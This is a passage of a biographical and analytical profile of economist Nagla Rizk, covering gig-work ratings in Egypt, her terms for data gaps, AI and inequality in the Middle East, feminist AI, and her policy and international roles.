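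Fairwork interviewed six to ten workers per platform, 60 to 100 in all, and says that it did not seek a representative sample. The team found some through advertisements and others through earlier interviewees. It gave workers a supermarket voucher worth 150 pounds and another worth 50 for referring a colleague, which may have attracted those who most needed money. According to the methods section, all interviews were in English, which would have excluded many Egyptian couriers and cleaners. This may be an error copied from a British report, since the same section describes adapting the principles to the United Kingdom. Interviews on this scale can show whether a platform provides helmets or has an appeals process, but not how common a problem is among Uber's drivers.

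Several companies changed their policies after talking to the team. Fairwork's *Egypt* lists the following:

- Mrsool placed its terms under Egyptian law and added an anti-discrimination policy.
- Breadfast, a delivery company, adopted policies on data protection and discrimination.
- Orcas said that it was willing to recognise a trade union and made a tutor a moderator of its Facebook group.
- FilKhedma invited people with disabilities to apply for work.

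Four of the six platforms that Fairwork had rated before raised their scores. Fairwork probably deserves some credit, because several changes closely match its criteria and followed discussions with its researchers. But most of these changes are to documents, and a company can adopt a policy without treating anyone differently. Fairwork could check by asking workers a year later whether they had used the new procedures.

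That check may not happen, because Rizk's latest Berkman Klein profile describes her as a former leader of the Egyptian team and Fairwork's Egypt page lists no newer ratings. The project continues in other countries, and Fairwork (2026) published its first scores for Thailand.

Ratings and interviews can't show what would have happened to workers without the platforms. Rizk helped carry out an experiment on Uber passengers in Egypt that comes closer to answering that kind of question. According to J-PAL's *Ride-Hailing Services to Increase Urban Mobility in Egypt*, researchers worked with Uber to vary the price of rides in a study of 1,373 passengers, and halving fares more than quadrupled use. With Uber's agreement, a similar experiment could randomly assign drivers to different bonus rules and compare what women and men earn per hour.

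## Regional analysis of data and AI, and policy advice

### Open data before AI

Rizk's own surveys and interviews reached at most a few hundred people at a time. When she writes about whole countries, she relies on official statistics, published research and policy documents. In an early example, the *Arab Knowledge Report* of 2009, she and her co-authors reviewed education, information technology, research and innovation in the Arab countries, and treated freedom as one of the conditions for producing knowledge.

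Ten years later she wrote about the Middle East and North Africa for *The State of Open Data* (2019), an international survey. Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco, Palestine and Tunisia have set up national open data portals, but the data on a portal is open only if it comes in a format that software can read and on terms that allow reuse. In *3.8 Data for Development with Nagla Rizk*, an episode of the London School of Economics podcast Instant Coffee, Rizk cited the 2015 Open Data Barometer. Its researchers found online 71% of the government information they looked for in the Arab world, but only 1.48% of it was open.

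The second figure, 1.48%, probably means that almost none of the important datasets the barometer covered were open, not that anyone had measured all the region's data. The barometer covered fifteen kinds of dataset in each country, such as budgets and maps, and two open datasets out of 135 would give 1.48%. Rizk called the figure old but indicative. She added that Egypt's statistics agency had until recently published much of its data as PDFs, which people can read but programs cannot easily process.

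### AI in unequal economies

Rizk's main text on AI is "Artificial Intelligence and Inequality in the Middle East", a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020). Wright (2021) summarizes its argument under the same title. Governments in the region have pursued growth and new technology more than education or political participation, and the growth has not reached everyone. Many workers have low or medium skills, which puts their jobs at risk from automation. Many young people are used to the internet but have no work.

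Some of them could start businesses, and AI could help small firms enter markets. But a start-up needs data, and state statistics offices hold most of it and release little. Cloud computing is also too expensive for many young firms. Unless governments intervene, AI's gains are therefore likely to go to those who already have data, mainly large companies and the state.

In *Governance of Data and Data-driven Technology* (2024), Rizk and Tobias Schonwetter, a specialist in intellectual property law at the University of Cape Town, developed the part of this argument about firms. Data cost very little to copy, like the songs and software Rizk studied earlier, and this favours companies that start early and grow large. A platform with many users collects more data, which it can use to improve its service and attract more users, so a small rival cannot easily catch up. Rizk and Schonwetter want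 competition rules that deal with this advantage, and freedom of information laws that open up government data.

Opening data may help small firms less than they hope, because large companies can use the same data and have more engineers and computers. The region's supply of computing power falls 40% short of demand, and buyers wait two years on average for AI chips, according to ESCWA's *Artificial Intelligence Futures for the Arab Region* (2025), a United Nations report that Rizk wrote with four others. Open data would probably help most where a firm needs local facts more than computing power. This may be true of Hudhud, an Arabic app that advises farmers on crops and weather and is one of Rizk's examples of Egyptian AI.

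### Blindness, blur, myopia and lock

Rizk uses four terms for problems with data. One of them, *data blindness*, means that official data leave people out, so policymakers do not see them. Her example is the 500 pounds that Egypt offered informal workers during the Covid-19 pandemic. The state counted 2.5 million such workers, but researchers put the number at 20 million. People whose identity cards recorded irregular work could apply, but those whose cards recorded no work could not. The form listed trades such as carpenter and welder, which are mostly men's jobs in Egypt. Workers also had to apply online and collect the money from a cash machine.

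The last two obstacles come from poor access to technology and would remain even if the state had perfect data. Rizk also gives no figure for how many women missed the payment. But the identity-card rule fits her argument well, because it would exclude a woman who cleaned houses for cash if her card said she did not work.

*Data blur* means that totals and averages hide differences between groups. In ESCWA's figures for 2024, for example, 49% of people in the Arab region were in the labour force, but the rate was 74% for men and 19% for women. A policy designed around the average would suit neither men nor women.

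*Data myopia* is harder to define. Wright uses it for national methods that capture only part of the population, as when officials collect data in the better-connected parts of a rural area and treat those parts as typical of the whole. Rizk and Schonwetter describe a related fault, in which analysts look at a country from above through a single measure. Rizk's example is economic growth. Just before the 2011 uprisings, it was 5.1% in Egypt and 3.5% in Tunisia, which on its own suggested that both countries were doing well.

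*Data lock* means that whoever holds the data keeps them closed, lets them go out of date or does not disclose how they were collected. Governments do this, and so do companies, such as ride-hailing firms with their pay records.

The terms overlap, and Rizk does not always distinguish them, but the problems they describe need different remedies. Blindness requires new surveys that reach the missing people. For blur, a statistics office may only need to publish breakdowns of data it already has. Correcting myopia requires using other indicators alongside growth, such as poverty rates. A government can end its own data lock by releasing the data it holds, but it would need a law to make companies do the same.

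Better data also carry risks for the people they describe. Many informal workers avoid the state because they do not want to pay tax. Rizk's centre works with women who sell goods through Facebook and WhatsApp, and is seeking tax breaks for them so that they will not be afraid to register. Tax breaks would not protect them from surveillance, however. Rizk and Schonwetter warn that security agencies in the region hold personal data, and that fewer than half of Arab countries have data protection laws. Where the law does not limit how officials use data, some people may be safer if the state has no data on them.

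### Three tensions and a more pessimistic view

In March 2024 Rizk discussed the region's future with Omer Shah, an anthropologist who studies Mecca. In Rizk and Shah (2024), *Beyond Robots*, she named three tensions:

- Technology can reduce inequality, but it can also deepen it.
- Arab governments have promoted economic freedom more than civil liberties, and big technology companies more than small businesses.
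- Governments often invest in technology and neglect the laws, business conditions and skills that people need to benefit from it.

The third repeats the argument of her Ottawa lecture, and she calls the mistake technological determinism. On the podcast she illustrated it with Egypt, which invested in digital infrastructure from the 1990s. Economic growth sometimes reached 7%, but in her account it came with extreme inequality that led to the uprising of January 2011. The timing is weak evidence for that claim. Household surveys from before 2011 showed only moderate income inequality in Egypt, and economists disagree about whether the surveys missed the richest families. If they did, they are an example of data blindness. Otherwise, unemployment, corruption and police abuse may explain more of the anger.

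Rizk is nevertheless conditionally optimistic. More than 60% of Egyptians are under 30, the region has many graduates, and more young people have started businesses since the Arab Spring. She wants the region's richer countries to lead joint investment in AI, and all countries in the region to harmonise their data laws. She questioned how realistic this was, saying that political will exists, but mostly for large businesses that cooperate with the government.

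Shah was more pessimistic. He lived between Jeddah and Mecca from 2017 to 2019, and described start-ups there that use cameras and software to detect overcrowding among pilgrims. He argued that enthusiasm for AI leads people to treat political and social problems as technical faults, so they keep adjusting the system and never find a lasting solution. He also argued that AI hides the human work it depends on, such as that of Mecca's traditional pilgrim guides.

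Rizk and Shah disagree largely about whether governments can be persuaded to use AI to benefit people with little power. Rizk thinks they can, but her remark about political will is evidence for Shah's side. His main case, however, is a rich state's showcase project, which is weaker evidence about a small Egyptian firm that advises farmers.

Rizk's first priority is training. Wright doubts that a lack of skills is the main problem and blames a lack of jobs that use the skills people already have. Rizk's figure of 22% unemployment among people with advanced education in Egypt seems to support him. ESCWA, however, argues that universities teach too much theory and too few of the skills employers want.

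Both explanations may be partly right. Egyptian AI companies have told Rizk that they struggle to keep skilled staff, who leave for the Gulf or other richer countries. So people with the right training do find work, but often abroad. More training would help those graduates, but it would help Egyptian firms less unless pay and working conditions also improved.

### Feminist AI and its examples

Since 2025, Rizk's statements have focused on women. She describes feminist AI as taking apart systems that oppress people and then building inclusive ones, which goes further than checking a finished program for bias. In her entry in the directory of the A+ Alliance, a coalition for inclusive algorithms, she describes women as missing from the data, the design of algorithms and policymaking. Carver quotes her as warning in March 2026 that "if women are invisible in the data, they will be invisible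 in the policy."

Women in the region are much closer to equality with men in science and engineering degrees than in jobs in those fields. Carver calls this the gender paradox. The gap suggests that universities alone cannot supply the missing designers, because many women with the training do not end up working in those fields.

Carver illustrates biased AI with several well-known cases, some of which are weaker than they look. For example, Carver says a biased dataset led Apple's credit card to give men 10 to 20 times as much credit as their wives. The claim goes back to customer complaints in 2019. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. It found that women and men with similar credit records had generally received similar terms, but criticised the card's customer service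 and lack of transparency. In the magazine version, Carver leaves out Apple's name but still blames biased algorithms.

The case does support a narrower point, which Rizk usually emphasises, that inequality can come from who appears in the data. If a couple's loans have always been in the husband's name, his wife has a shorter credit record. A lender that treats similar records alike will still offer her less, even if the couple share everything they own.

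Carver also reports that women make up 36% of Google's image results for "doctor" and 96% for "domestic helper". The first figure is close to women's actual share of doctors in the United States, so it may accurately reflect an unequal profession. The second probably overstates women's share of domestic workers, which is about three quarters worldwide. Amazon's hiring tool, another of her examples, learned to prefer men, but Amazon abandoned it and said its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates.

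The evidence closest to Rizk's own research is about ride-hailing. Bonuses for long hours put women with children at a disadvantage, as the previous section explained. Carver adds that some women make up for this by driving at unusual hours when fares are higher, sometimes in remote areas with poor phone coverage. The bonus rule therefore exposes these women to danger as well as lost pay.

Rizk also argues that technology for the region should be based on local realities, which requires local data. An ESCWA publication recommends AI models trained on Arabic, including its dialects, so that more people can use public services and educational material. But it argues that not every country should build its own model, because the cost could take money from more urgent needs and some countries would do better to adapt foreign systems with partners.

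The same ESCWA report contains a short passage on extreme risks. It notes that some AI developers worry about whether humans will keep control, and that people ask whether AI could become superintelligent, but it does not assess how likely this is. The passage is joint work under another lead author, so it does not establish Rizk's own opinion. Her paper with Schonwetter and her 2024 and 2026 interviews are about data, work and inequality, and her view of loss of control is unknown.

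### Policy work in Egypt

Rizk's profiles credit her with contributing to several Egyptian policies. How much she contributed is harder to establish than what the government adopted.

Egypt's communications ministry adopted a national strategy for free and open-source software in 2014. CopyrightX, the American University in Cairo and Rizk herself all state in profiles that she wrote it. Rizk and Schonwetter cite it as the ministry's document without naming an author, so the evidence for her authorship comes from these profiles. The claim is plausible because she had published a study of Egypt's open-source sector four years earlier. None of the profiles covers whether government offices then changed their software.

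Rizk served on both the civil society group and the ministerial committee that drafted a freedom of information bill, but this work has not led to a law. Egypt's 2014 constitution gives citizens a right to official information, but Rizk and Schonwetter wrote in August 2024 that the country still had no law to put it into effect. They count only three of 22 countries in the region with such laws (Jordan, Lebanon and Tunisia), though they also mention a 2018 law in Morocco, which would make four.

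Rizk says that the government quoted her research in its 2017 decision to regulate ride-hailing. The rules that followed, in Resolution 2180 of 2019, required payments that small firms and their drivers could not afford, and local companies thought officials had written them for Uber and other large platforms. Rizk and Schonwetter call the resolution a "worst-case scenario". Officials had evidently read her work, but there is little sign that it shaped the terms they set.

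She also served as the knowledge economy expert for Vision 2030, Egypt's long-term development strategy, although her profiles do not specify what she contributed.

Her role in AI policy is the most prominent of these. The Berkman Klein Center profile calls her a major contributor to "Egypt's first AI Strategy 2019", while the introduction to her exchange with Shah dates the strategy to 2021. The dates probably differ because Egypt created its National Council for Artificial Intelligence in 2019 and published the strategy in 2021, so 2021 is the better date for the document. In her A+ Alliance entry, which she seems to have written between those years, Rizk says that she sits on the technical committee for the council "drafting" the strategy.

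She was also a member of the council's Technical Secretariat. MEA-INDL still described this as a current role in November 2025, but the newer Berkman Klein profile describes it as a past one. It had probably ended by 2026, and possibly earlier, since conference organisers often reuse old biographies.

She criticised policy while holding the position. In the March 2024 exchange, whose introduction lists her as a member, she said that small businesses and citizens had been less lucky than large companies, and that Egypt had a data protection law but not yet the detailed rules to apply it. Rizk and Schonwetter add that the 2020 law does not cover the central bank and that the government drafted it without consulting civil society.

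### International roles

The Berkman Klein profile, which dates from about 2026, lists these current roles but gives no starting dates:

- member of the Academic Advisory Body on Emerging Technologies of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies
- member of the advisory committee of the Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries by their capacity for innovation
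- leader of data collection in the Middle East and North Africa for the 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI
- member of the academic network of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group

AUC's older profile also lists her as a member of the International Economic Association's executive committee and the responsible AI index's expert advisory committee. She previously served on the World Economic Forum's Global Future Councils and the data governance group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

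Rizk's work on the responsible AI index is closest to her own research. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) ranks Egypt 48th, with a score of 41.26. Jordan comes next with 40.46, and the United Arab Emirates (38.54) and Saudi Arabia (33.36) rank lower. But a different index, which ESCWA cites, puts the two Gulf states ahead of the other Arab countries in developing AI. The contrast fits her argument that investment in technology is not enough.

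It is unclear whether her team supplied Egypt's data, because the index lists the country under Africa, while MEA-INDL describes Rizk as leader of the Middle East chapter. If they did supply it, she helped assess policies she had helped write, and an independent check of Egypt's score would be worthwhile.
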